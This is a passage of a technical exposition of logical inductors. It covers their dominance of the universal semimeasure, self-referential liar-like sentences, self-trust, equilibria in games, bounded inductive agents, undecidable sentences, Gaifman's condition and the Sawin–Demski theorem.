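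The length of the program matters here, and the program may be much shorter than the sentence it prints. A short program can print an enormously long sentence about a billion bits that are all 1. A sentence that lists 1,000 coin tosses usually needs a program of about 1,000 bits.

### Dominating the universal semimeasure

An inductor can predict bits if its language includes extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the theory doesn't mention. Each symbol stands for one bit and is true if that bit is 1. The probability of the string 01101 is the limit price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅", written P∞(01101). The probability that the next bit is 1 is P∞(011011)/P∞(01101). Unlike in Solomonoff's mixture, the probabilities of the two next bits always add up to 1.

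Let M be the universal semimeasure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string σ,

P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ)

The Occam bounds are too weak to prove this. M includes a predictor that always expects a 1, so M gives a string of n ones at least a fixed positive probability, however large n is. The Occam lower bound for the same string falls towards 0 as n grows, because the program that prints the string has to specify n.

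The proof needs a trader that compares prices with M directly. Running the programs in the mixture for longer and longer gives estimates that approach M from below. Trader k buys a share in a string σ when its price is less than 1/(2k + 2) of the current estimate of M(σ), and stops when it has spent $1.

1. Imagine choosing a sequence of bits at random according to M. Trader k's shares would then pay at least 2k + 2 dollars on average for every dollar spent.
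2. If no constant C worked, some string would have a limit price below M(σ)/(8k + 8). Trader k could keep buying it until the average payout reached k + 1 dollars. It can afford this, because reaching that average takes no more than about 50 cents.
3. At least one sequence of bits must pay as much as the average. The theory does not mention the bits, so this sequence is true in some plausible world, where trader k is at least k dollars ahead.

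Combining the traders as before again produces one that exploits the market.

The theorem is about limit prices, so the price of a string on a particular day may be far too low. The theorem also doesn't settle whether two logical inductors dominate each other.

### What a factor of one in a million allows

Suppose C is one in a million. Since a million is about 2²⁰, the inductor's total log loss never exceeds M's by more than about 20 bits, however long the sequence runs. If M's probabilities are always at least 1/1024 of a computable predictor's, M loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor, so the inductor loses at most about 30 bits more.

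The size of the factor matters most when there is little evidence. Imagine a forecaster that gives probability one in a million to "every bit is 1" and the rest to a fair coin. If the bits really are all 1, each one doubles the odds in favour of the correct hypothesis:

| Ones observed | Probability of "every bit is 1" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |
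| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The forecaster's predictions barely change over the first ten bits, but by the thirtieth its starting point has almost no effect on them. A weaker pattern takes much longer. If 60% of the bits are 1 and the correct hypothesis gives each bit a 60% chance of being 1, each observation provides on average about 0.029 bits of evidence against a fair coin, so making up a factor of a million takes about 690 observations.

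The inequality doesn't restrict when the losses occur. An inductor could match M's probabilities for a billion bits and then give a probability of only one in a million to a bit that M predicts with near certainty. If that bit occurs, the inductor uses up its whole allowance in one step. It could also use almost all of it by giving the actual bit half of M's probability on 19 occasions.

The theorem doesn't give a value for C, which could be smaller than one in a million. For the 2016 algorithm, we can calculate a lower bound from the combined trader's position on the firm's list. If the combined trader is number 10, so that it can gain less than $6,144, the proof gives a C of at least about one in 540 million, or 29 bits. If it is number 100, the guarantee is only 209 bits, and the 60% pattern could need about 7,200 observations.

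### Why the universal semimeasure does not dominate in return

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the inductor's dominance is strict, meaning that M does not dominate the limit prices. For any constant, however large, there is a string σ for which P∞(σ) is more than that constant times M(σ).

The proof uses a set of infinite bit sequences that no program can compute. Each computer program has a number and runs on the input 0. Some programs halt and print 0, some halt and print 1, and the rest do something else or run forever. A sequence is "correct" if bit i is 0 when program i prints 0, and 1 when program i prints 1. The other bits can have any value.

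No program can compute a correct sequence. If one did, another program could look up its own number i, compute bit i of the sequence, and print the opposite value, so bit i would be wrong.

However, a program can list the requirements a correct sequence must meet. It runs all the programs side by side and adds "not bᵢ" to the list when program i prints 0, or "bᵢ" when it prints 1. The requirements are consistent with one another and with the theory, so by the theorem about infinite lists of axioms, the limit prices give the set of correct sequences positive total probability.

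M gives the correct sequences probability 0. Suppose it gave them 10%. For some length k, the strings of k bits that begin correct sequences have a total probability of at most 12% under M. There are finitely many of these strings, so a program can contain them all. To find bit n, the program approximates M from below until it has found 8% of the probability on continuations of these strings that include bit n, and then chooses the more probable value of the bit. At least 4% of the probability is on the chosen value. If this value were wrong, at most 12% − 4% = 8% would remain for the correct sequences, but they have 10%. So the chosen value is never wrong, and the program computes a correct sequence, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other positive percentage.

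To show that the dominance is strict, suppose the inductor gives the correct sequences a total probability of 1%. As strings get longer, the total probability that M gives to those that begin correct sequences falls towards 0. Once that total is below one in a hundred million, the inductor must give at least one of these strings more than a million times as much probability as M does.

This also rules out a simpler way of assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, which is to number the sentences, treat their truth values as bits, and condition M on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that M's probability that all the axioms listed so far are true must go to 0 as the list grows, so the conditional probabilities may misbehave. A logical inductor's limit probability for the same list stays above a fixed positive number.

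### Accuracy on a given day

Some philosophers defend the probability axioms by appealing to accuracy rather than bets. A common score for inaccuracy is the sum of squared differences between a forecast and the truth values. A forecast is accuracy-dominated if some other forecast has a lower score in every possible world.

Suppose a market prices both A and "not A" at 60 cents. If A is true, the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and it is the same if A is false. Pricing both at 50 cents gives a better (lower) score of 0.5 in either case. De Finetti proved that, under this score, the forecasts that avoid accuracy dominance on a finite list of sentences are exactly those that obey the probability axioms.

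The result depends on which worlds count as possible. If only worlds consistent with Peano arithmetic count, avoiding accuracy dominance requires logical omniscience, just as avoiding every Dutch book does.

A logical inductor can also fail a more lenient test, which counts all the worlds that are plausible on the day. On the ruined day 23, A and "not A" are both priced at zero. This gives a score of 1 in every plausible world, while prices of 50 cents would give a better score of 0.5. The market is still a logical inductor because the criterion places no condition on any single day's prices.

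In the limit, the problem disappears. If a sentence has probability p, the expected score of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q = p. If another forecast had a lower score than the limit prices in every world consistent with the theory, its average score, with the worlds weighted by the limit prices, would also be lower. But the limit prices already have the lowest possible average, so no such forecast exists. The same argument applies on every day to the markets in Kosoy's framework, because their prices must form a probability distribution over the outcomes that remain possible. This protection against dominance comes from the extra condition in her definition, not from the limit on what traders can win.

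However, the criterion limits the total of such avoidable inaccuracy over all days. Suppose A₁, A₂, A₃, … is an efficiently computable list of sentences, and the prices of Aₙ and "not Aₙ" on day n add up to 1 + δₙ. Lowering both prices by δₙ/2 improves the score by δₙ²/2, whether Aₙ is true or false. A trader who sells δₙ shares of each sentence, or buys |δₙ| shares of each if δₙ is negative, gains δₙ² dollars without risk.

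The trader never loses, and its total gain is the sum of δₙ² over all days. In a logical inductor this sum must therefore be finite, and so must the total improvement in the score, which is half that sum. The ruined day 23 adds 0.5 to that total.

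## Sentences about the forecaster's own prices

The truth of a sentence can depend on its own price. In some cases only one price can last, but when several can, the criterion doesn't determine which one does.

### The liar sentence

If orders could jump, a trader could exploit any market by betting on sentences that are true exactly when they cost less than 50 cents. These are versions of the classical liar sentence, "this sentence is false", with a low price in place of falsehood. More generally, fix a rational number p between 0 and 1, and for each day n let Xₙ be a sentence for which the theory proves

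Xₙ if and only if Pₙ(Xₙ) < p

Such sentences exist by Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Each market has its own liar sentences, because these sentences contain the market's program.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor, Pₙ(Xₙ) approaches p as n grows. If p is 0.8, the price approaches 80 cents.

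Their proof extends the result about linear inequalities to coefficients that vary continuously with the market's prices. It starts from the quantity

Ind(Pₙ(Xₙ) < p) × (1 − Xₙ)

where Xₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This is zero in every world consistent with the theory. If the price is p or more, the ramp is zero, and if the price is below p, then Xₙ is true and the second factor is zero. The market's own valuation of the quantity must therefore approach zero too:

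Ind(Pₙ(Xₙ) < p) × (1 − Pₙ(Xₙ)) → 0

If the price is below p by more than the width of the ramp, the first factor is 1 and the second is more than 1 − p. The price can be that low on only finitely many days. A similar argument rules out prices above p.

The ramp's width on day n can be as small as 1/2ⁿ, so from some day on the price is within 1/2ⁿ dollars of p. If day 100 is past that point, the price of X₁₀₀ is within 10⁻³⁰ dollars of 80 cents.

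The price can't be exactly 80 cents every day, because Xₙ would then always be false, and a trader could gain 80 cents each time by selling a share and waiting for the refutation before selling another. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, Xₙ would always be true and a buyer would gain 20 cents each time. One loss of 80 cents cancels four gains of 20 cents, so the buyer breaks even if Xₙ is true on four days out of five. By the theorem about bias, 80% is a limit point of the proportion of true sentences. If the proportion converges, the price is just below 80 cents on about four days in five and at or just above 80 cents on the rest.

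A trader who could tell these two kinds of day apart would get rich. But suppose its order changes linearly with the price, from buying one share at 79 cents to selling one at 81 cents. When the price is 10⁻³⁰ dollars away from 80 cents, this trader buys or sells only 10⁻²⁸ shares. It would trade more if its order changed more steeply with the price, but the price approaches 80 cents faster than any efficient trader can increase that steepness.

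Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being asked by a friend with a very precise brain scanner how likely the following claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." The claim is false if you are nearly certain of it then, and true if you doubt it. Your probability has to end up so close to 80% that you can't guess whether the scanner will show it below that.

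Today's price for *tomorrow's* liar sentence also approaches 80 cents, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying it today and selling it tomorrow, or by selling it today and buying it back tomorrow. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* uses liar sentences to construct two inductors whose average is not an inductor.

### Introspection

Most sentences about prices are not paradoxical. For example, "A costs more than 70 cents on day n" depends on the price of A rather than on the sentence's own price. Proving such a sentence generally requires running the market's program, but a logical inductor learns to price it correctly on day n itself.

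The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues assumes a theory that can represent all computable functions. It takes an efficiently computable list of sentences A₁, A₂, …, bounds aₙ and bₙ that a trader could calculate from the prices, and efficiently computable positive margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Let Bₙ be the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ". Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

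- If the price of Aₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ at both ends, Bₙ costs more than 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of Aₙ is outside the interval by more than δₙ, Bₙ costs less than εₙ.

Suppose Aₙ costs 71 cents and the margin is half a cent. Then, for large n, the sentence "Aₙ costs more than 70 cents today" must cost nearly $1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying this sentence only on days when it is true. The trader would buy nothing when Aₙ costs 70 cents or less, and gradually more as the price of Aₙ rises above 70 cents.

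The theorem does not cover prices within the margin around aₙ or bₙ, which is where the price of a liar sentence ends up.

### Self-trust

A Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer must already be convinced today. More generally, her probability today is the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version for logical inductors. Let m = f(n) be a later day than n, where a program can compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n). The later day can be tomorrow or day 2ⁿ. For any efficiently computable list of sentences,

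Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ("Pₘ(Aₙ)") → 0

where Eₙ is the market's expected value on day n. So for large n, an inductor can't price Aₙ at 30 cents today while its other prices imply an average price of 60 cents tomorrow.

The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor expects *if* its later price turns out to be high. Let pₙ be thresholds that a trader could calculate from the prices, and let I be the ramp Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ), with an efficiently computable width. The theorem states that

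Eₙ(Aₙ × I) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(I) − error

where the error shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing by Eₙ(I) gives the informal reading: given that Aₙ will later cost more than 95 cents, its conditional price today is at least about 95 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues, who say they are speaking roughly, add that this holds even if Aₙ seems unlikely now.

If Eₙ(I) is 0.001 and the error is still 0.002, dividing still leaves any conditional price possible. The informal reading is therefore safe only if the expected value of the ramp doesn't shrink to zero along with the error.

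A liar sentence about a future price shows why the theorem needs the ramp. Let Aₙ be true exactly when its price on day m is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, Aₙ is false, so today's price for Aₙ conditional on that event should be near zero. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require a conditional price of at least 50 cents, so it would be false. With a ramp that starts at 50 cents, both sides of the inequality go to zero, because the price on day m is too close to 50 cents for I to be far above zero. With a threshold of 49 cents and a narrow ramp, I equals 1 when n is large, and the theorem correctly states that today's price for Aₙ is at least about 49 cents.

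### "My price is above one half"

Reversing the liar sentence gives a sentence Yₙ that is true exactly when its price on day n is *more* than 50 cents, so its price determines whether it is true. Similarly, a machine could switch on a lamp at noon if the price of "the lamp comes on at noon" is more than 50 cents, and leave it off otherwise.

| Price of Yₙ on day n | Yₙ | Profit for a trader |
|---|---|---|
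| $0 | False | None |
| $0.30 | False | 30 cents by selling |
| $0.50 exactly, every day | False | 50 cents by selling |
| A hair above or below $0.50, unpredictably | True on half the days | None |
| $0.70 | True | 30 cents by buying |
| $1 | True | None |

The argument about the liar sentence shows that if Yₙ costs clearly more than 50 cents, its price must be near $1, and if it costs clearly less, its price must be near $0. So from some day on, the price of Yₙ on day n is always near $0, 50 cents or $1. If it is near 50 cents on infinitely many days, the theorem about bias applies to those days, and one half is a limit point of the proportion of them on which Yₙ is true.

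All three possibilities can occur in a forecaster that no efficient trader can exploit. For $0 and $1, choose any efficiently computable list of zeros and ones, such as 1 on odd days and 0 on even days. Have the deductive process also list Yₙ on day n if entry n is 1, and "not Yₙ" if it is 0. Run the 2016 algorithm with this process, then overwrite its price for Yₙ on day n with entry n. The added sentences are correct because Yₙ refers to the overwritten price, and a price of 1 makes Yₙ true while a price of 0 makes it false. Adding them doesn't change the theory, because arithmetic already proves each one.

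Nobody can gain by trading Yₙ on day n, because its price equals its payout in every plausible world. The rest of the argument is the same as for the ruined day 23, except that the copied trader's formulas now include the entries of the list. So the lamp can be on every day, off every day, or on every third day.

Prices near 50 cents need a different construction. Each day the market maker works out the traders' combined order for Yₙ at a price of 50 cents. If they are buying, it sets the price at exactly 50 cents, which makes Yₙ false. If they are selling, it sets the price a tiny amount higher, which makes Yₙ true. The order changes continuously with the price, so it is almost the same at both prices, and the traders lose about 50 cents a share either way. The market maker finds prices for the other sentences as usual. The deductive process can list Yₙ or its negation the next day.

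### Truth frequencies that cross the price several times

The two kinds of sentence are extreme cases of a more general one. Let uₙ be a number between 0 and 1 made from remote digits of π, let f be a function from prices to frequencies, and let Sₙ be true exactly when

uₙ < f(Pₙ(Sₙ))

If the digits behave like random ones, a fraction f(x) of the sentences priced at x are true. For the liar sentence, f drops from 1 to 0 at x = p, and for the reversed sentence, it jumps from 0 to 1 just above x = 1/2.

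Suppose f is continuous and built from the operations that traders may use, and no patient weighting generated from the market's prices can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than f predicts. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on varying frequencies then implies that Pₙ(Sₙ) − f(Pₙ(Sₙ)) approaches zero, so the price can settle only at a value p where f(p) = p. At least one such value exists because f is continuous, but there may be many. If f(p) = p for every p, the sentences are true at the frequency given by their prices, whatever those prices are.

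For example, f(p) has three crossings if it is 0.1 for prices up to 30 cents, rises linearly from 30 to 70 cents, and is 0.9 for prices of 70 cents or more.

| Price | Frequency of truth | Average profit per share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10% | None |
| $0.20 | 10% | 10 cents by selling |
| $0.40 | 30% | 10 cents by selling |
| $0.50 | 50% | None |
| $0.60 | 70% | 10 cents by buying |
| $0.80 | 90% | 10 cents by buying |
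| $0.90 | 90% | None |

The criterion allows a market to stay at 50 cents, even though the crossing there looks unstable. Just above 50 cents, buyers profit and tend to push the price up, and just below it, sellers profit and tend to push it down. But the criterion depends only on the profits traders can make at the market's actual prices, and if the price stays at 50 cents, half the sentences are true and traders have nothing to gain.

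### Which price the algorithm finds

The criterion doesn't select among these solutions. The 2016 algorithm's behavior depends on its measure over Turing machines, meaning the weights that the trading firm gives to different programs. In a small model of this, the firm holds only two traders, which order 0.9 − p and 0.1 − p shares of Sₙ, and the deductive process settles each sentence before the next day.

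If the first trader has weight 0.6 and the second has weight 0.4, their orders cancel at 58 cents. At that price, 66% of the sentences are true. The second trader sells 0.48 shares a day and loses an average of 8 cents on each, or nearly 4 cents a day. With a budget of $5, it runs out of money after roughly 130 days. The first trader then sets the price alone, at 90 cents, and 90% of the sentences are true. If the weights are swapped, the price starts at 42 cents, and 34% of the sentences are true. The first trader eventually runs out of money, the price falls to 10 cents, and 90% of the sentences are false.

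The order in which the market maker tries prices also affects which price it chooses. Suppose the firm holds a single trader, which has computed f and orders f(p) − p shares. If the market maker tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it settles on 0 for the first three days, while the permitted gain is still large. From day 4 on, it rejects both 0 and 1 and picks 1/2, the crossing that looked unstable. If it tried 1/10 first, it would stay at 10 cents.

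For sentences about the forecaster's own prices, the weights affect which sentences are true as well as what the forecaster believes. In the model with two traders, exchanging the weights changes the proportion of true sentences from 90% to 10%, and the market forecasts accurately in both cases. Someone who built a forecaster whose forecasts influenced events would therefore have good reason to care which solution it reached. It is reasonable to set this effect aside if the aim is a general theorem about the full algorithm, because nobody can trace how its traders interact, the list of programs is arbitrary, and reordering the list may change the result.

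### Games with several equilibria

The same problem arises in games when each player's best move depends on what the others are likely to do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. If both expect the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, each does best by acting as forecast. The same is true if they expect the second driver to swerve and the first to go straight.

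In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and the players choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends a move to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Suppose the two drivers in a daily game of Chicken take turns swerving, and both forecasters have learned the pattern. Over many days this amounts to a correlated equilibrium in which the date is the signal, but the drivers' choices aren't independent, so it isn't a Nash equilibrium of a single game. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives an example, which it describes as contrived, in which players who predict each other with logical inductors reach a correlated equilibrium of Chicken that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

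*Math for AI safety* suggests using logical inductors when a program must decide whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program before there is any proof of what the other will do. It contrasts this with FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A", then it proves A. Taking A to be "both FairBots cooperate" shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

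This theorem has no counterpart for prices. Suppose a program cooperates with its own copy on day n if "this program cooperates on day n" is priced above 50 cents. The quoted sentence is Yₙ again. The copies cooperate every day under one logical inductor and never under another.

Even a single player can get stuck in this way. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that can take $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to compare them. With some inductors, the agent doesn't learn to take the $10. If the prices imply that taking the $10 would turn out badly, the agent takes the $5, and no bet on what happens after taking the $10 ever pays out. The inductor that the algorithm produces depends on the order of the traders, so that order acts somewhat like a built-in preference for the $5.

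### Agents that have to test what they reject

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this trap by requiring experiments. Their agent faces a set of options each day, chooses one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also announces an estimate of the reward. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for it. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

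- **No overestimation.** The average of the estimates minus the rewards must not stay above zero by any fixed margin in the long run.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must test it by taking the option it recommends. Add up the rewards minus the promises over these tests. On the days when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, this total must fall without limit.

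If the rewards are 0.5 and 1 instead of $5 and $10, one hypothesis recommends the $10 option and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct in every test, so the hypothesis's total never falls below zero. The second condition therefore allows the agent's estimate to be below 1 on only finitely many days. The first condition then requires the agent's average reward to approach 1, so the agent takes the $10 option on almost all days.

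The same reasoning settles a decision problem that resembles the liar sentence. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A reasoner who knew every logical fact, including its own choice, would always see that the option it didn't choose was better. But the hypothesis "take the first option and get 0.5" is correct every time the agent follows it, while the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. The agent therefore learns to take the first option almost always.

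Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) on day n for hypothesis i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so one that has run out of money can eventually bid again. In the logical induction algorithm, by contrast, a trader that has used up its whole budget never trades again under that budget.

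When two such agents play each other, they can still end up in different equilibria, even though they experiment. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player can secure at least 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent's long-run average reward is at least the amount it can secure, provided its class of hypotheses includes some very simple ones. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than they can secure, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. In this game, a pair can cooperate almost always or average barely more than 0.25 each.

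The proof shows why the tests don't end cooperation. Both agents estimate 0.5 every day, and on most days both cooperate. On rare days, which they pick together at random, one agent tries out a move and the other makes the reply that hurts it most. The hypothesis "defect and get 0.9" is tested only on such days, when the other agent defects too. The agent testing it then earns 0.25, which is 0.65 less than predicted, and the hypothesis's total falls by that amount with each test. The agent never learns that defecting on an ordinary day would have earned it 1.

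The result holds for any classes of hypotheses, so cleverer hypotheses don't narrow the range of outcomes. But it shows only that such pairs exist, and this pair depends on perfectly coordinated tests. Oesterheld and colleagues present it as a way for agents to learn to cooperate where many standard learning methods end in defection. They leave open whether these agents' frequencies of play converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. They conjecture that one could build such agents from logical inductors by adding random or pseudorandom choices.

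## Sentences that are never proved or refuted

Running the market's program eventually settles any sentence about the market's price on a particular day, but an undecidable sentence is never proved or refuted, so its shares never pay out or become worthless. The sentence's price still converges, but only price movements and logical relations to other sentences constrain its limit.

### What a trader can gain

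Suppose that A is undecidable and costs p dollars every day. On every day, A is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. A trader who deals only in A has one worth in the first kind of world, W₁, and another in the second, W₀. A share bought for p gains 1 − p if A is true and loses p if A is false, and a sale does the reverse, so however the trader trades,

p × W₁ + (1 − p) × W₀ = 0

If the trader never falls more than L dollars behind, it can never be more than L(1 − p)/p dollars ahead when A is true, or Lp/(1 − p) dollars ahead when A is false. With a price p of 30 cents and a loss limit L of $5, these amounts are $11.67 and $2.14. So nobody can exploit a constant price by trading A alone, whether the price is 1 cent or 99 cents.

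The first limit disappears when p = 0 and the second when p = 1, so the limit price of an undecidable sentence must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Traders who buy low and sell high force the price to converge, but not to any particular value. The theorems about calibration and bias don't narrow the value further, because they cover only decidable sentences.

Coherence in the limit does little to constrain the probability of a sentence that is never proved or refuted. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, describe a coherent assignment defined by going through a list of all sentences. The procedure accepts each sentence that is consistent with arithmetic and with everything accepted so far, and otherwise accepts its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0. If the list starts with "Peano arithmetic is consistent", that sentence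 gets probability 1, and if it starts with the negation, the sentence gets 0. A weighted average of the two assignments is also coherent, and it can give the sentence any probability in between.

The trading criterion rules out the two extreme prices but doesn't determine a price between them. For example, suppose a logical inductor has a limit price of 20 cents for b₁, an extra symbol that the theory doesn't mention. We can make a new market by exchanging b₁ and "not b₁" wherever they occur, in both the list of proofs and the sentences for sale, and giving each sentence its counterpart's price. A trader that exploited the new market could exploit the old one by making the same exchange in its orders. The new market is therefore also a logical inductor over the same theory, but its limit price for b₁ is 80 cents.

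### When one undecidable sentence implies another

Let A be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and let B be "Peano arithmetic with A as an extra axiom is consistent". B implies A, because adding an axiom can't remove a contradiction. The converse is not provable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind doesn't prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic with A added doesn't prove B. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it neither proves nor refutes either sentence.

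Once the deductive process has proved that B implies A, three combinations of truth values for A and B remain possible. The table shows the value of buying one share of A and selling one share of B at three pairs of prices.

| | A at $0.60, B at $0.90 | Both at $0.60 | A at $0.90, B at $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true | +$0.30 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| A true, B false | +$1.30 | +$1.00 | +$0.70 |
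| Both false | +$0.30 | $0 | −$0.30 |

The first pair of prices gives the trader at least 30 cents a day in every plausible world. The second costs the trader nothing and gains a dollar a day in worlds where A is true and B is false, which remain plausible forever. If the two prices merely drew together, the trader could buy more pairs as the gap shrank and never spend more than $1 in total. Only the third pair is safe, so

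0 < P∞(B) < P∞(A) < 1

The size of the gap is left open. The limit prices of A and B could be 90 and 60 cents, 90 and 89 cents, or 2 cents and 1 cent. In the first case, the limit price of B given A is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The limit price of A given B is 1 in every case.

One can continue by adding B as an axiom, stating that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. Each of these sentences has a lower limit price than the one before. But they are all consistent with one another, so by the theorem about infinite lists of axioms, their limit prices stay above some fixed positive number.

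The price of A can also affect estimates of other quantities. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) modifies the 2016 algorithm to set every price to 0 forever if the list of proofs ever turns out to be contradictory. This never happens, so the prices stay the same. But Peano arithmetic can now prove that the price of "1 = 1" has a limit, which is $1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The market's expected value for this limit therefore converges to P∞(A). If P∞(A) is 90 cents, the price of "1 = 1" approaches $1 while the market's expected value for the limit of that price approaches only 90 cents. The market's expected values for the price on particular later days show no such discrepancy. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor avoids the discrepancy for the limit as well.

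### Gaifman's demand

In arithmetic, A is the sentence "for every x, x does not encode a proof of a contradiction". It is a Π₁ sentence, which means it has the form "for every x, ψ(x)" and a finite calculation settles each instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Peano arithmetic proves every instance of A, so each instance has a limit price of $1, and so does the conjunction of the first million. But the limit price of A is lower, say 90 cents.

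The other 10 cents is the limit price of "there is a proof of a contradiction", so the inductor gives a 10% chance that a search for a contradiction will eventually succeed. This is odd, because provability induction leads the inductor to rule out such a proof within any computable limit on its length. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to programs that never halt. For any efficiently computable list of such programs, the inductor rules out their halting within any computable time limit.

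In 1964 Gaifman proposed a condition that rules this out:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows

Garrabrant and colleagues include the Π₁ case in a list of 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. Logical inductors have the first 12 but not this one, the 13th. The property is intuitively appealing. Mercier and colleagues explain that "all swans are white" seems to mean that the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on. A person who had seen every swan would have no doubt left about the claim.

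Logical inductors fail the demand even for swans. Let E(x) be "swan number x is white", where the theory doesn't mention E, and consider this list of sentences:

- E(0), but not every swan is white
- E(0) and E(1), but not every swan is white
- E(0), E(1) and E(2), but not every swan is white

and so on. They are consistent with one another, so their limit prices all stay above some positive number, perhaps 1 cent. Suppose "every swan is white" has a limit price of 3 cents. The limit price of "the first n swans are white" then never falls below 4 cents, and the probability of the universal claim given n white swans never exceeds 3/4. The probability that the *next* swan is white does approach 1. An inductor can learn to predict every swan almost perfectly and remain unsure whether all of them are white.

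### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

The list about swans is consistent because the axioms of arithmetic don't determine what "every x" ranges over. Suppose we add a new symbol c to Peano arithmetic, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those. So no proof leads to a contradiction, and by Gödel's completeness theorem the whole collection has a model. This model, called a nonstandard model, contains all the ordinary numbers, followed by others greater than all of them.

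"There is a proof of a contradiction" is true in some nonstandard models of Peano arithmetic. The "proof" is encoded by a number larger than every ordinary number, so every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … of A holds while A is false. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic holds in such a model, so the corresponding world stays plausible forever, and a share of "not A" is worth $1 there. Adding true axioms can exclude particular nonstandard models, but by the argument with c, some always remain.

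Gaifman's condition excludes them all, at a high price. Mercier and colleagues prove that over Peano arithmetic, only one coherent assignment satisfies the condition for every formula ψ. It gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every other sentence. The proof adds one layer of "for every" and "there is" at a time:

1. If a finite calculation settles a sentence, Peano arithmetic proves or refutes it, so coherence gives it the right value.
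2. Suppose all the instances of ψ have the right values. If some ψ(k) is true, then "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)" has probability 1 once n reaches k, and the condition gives "there is an x such that ψ(x)" probability 1. If every instance is false, the condition gives it 0.
3. "For every x, ψ(x)" is the negation of "there is an x such that not ψ(x)", so its value is right as well.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. But a formula can describe the limit prices of any computable market, since it only has to describe the market's program and its long-run behavior. So no computable market can have limit prices of 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one.

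### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

The demand is easy to satisfy for Π₁ sentences alone. A forecaster can price every Π₁ sentence at $1, search for counterexamples, and cut the price to $0 when it finds one. The difficulty begins with Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that …". The twin prime conjecture is one, since it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

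Will Sawin and Abram Demski found the problem at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable forecaster that becomes certain of true Π₁ sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

A result of this kind has a short proof that uses a sentence similar to the liar sentence. Suppose that a market's prices are computable and converge, and that the limit price of every true Π₁ sentence is $1. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "for every k and m, there is a day after day m on which G costs less than 1/k dollars".

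1. Suppose G is false. Then for some k and m, G costs at least 1/k dollars on every day after day m. The sentence that states this is Π₁ and true, so its limit price is $1.
2. That sentence implies "not G", so the limit price of G must be 0. But G costs at least 1/k dollars on every day after day m, which is a contradiction.
3. So G is true. Its price falls below every positive amount, and since the price converges, its limit is 0.

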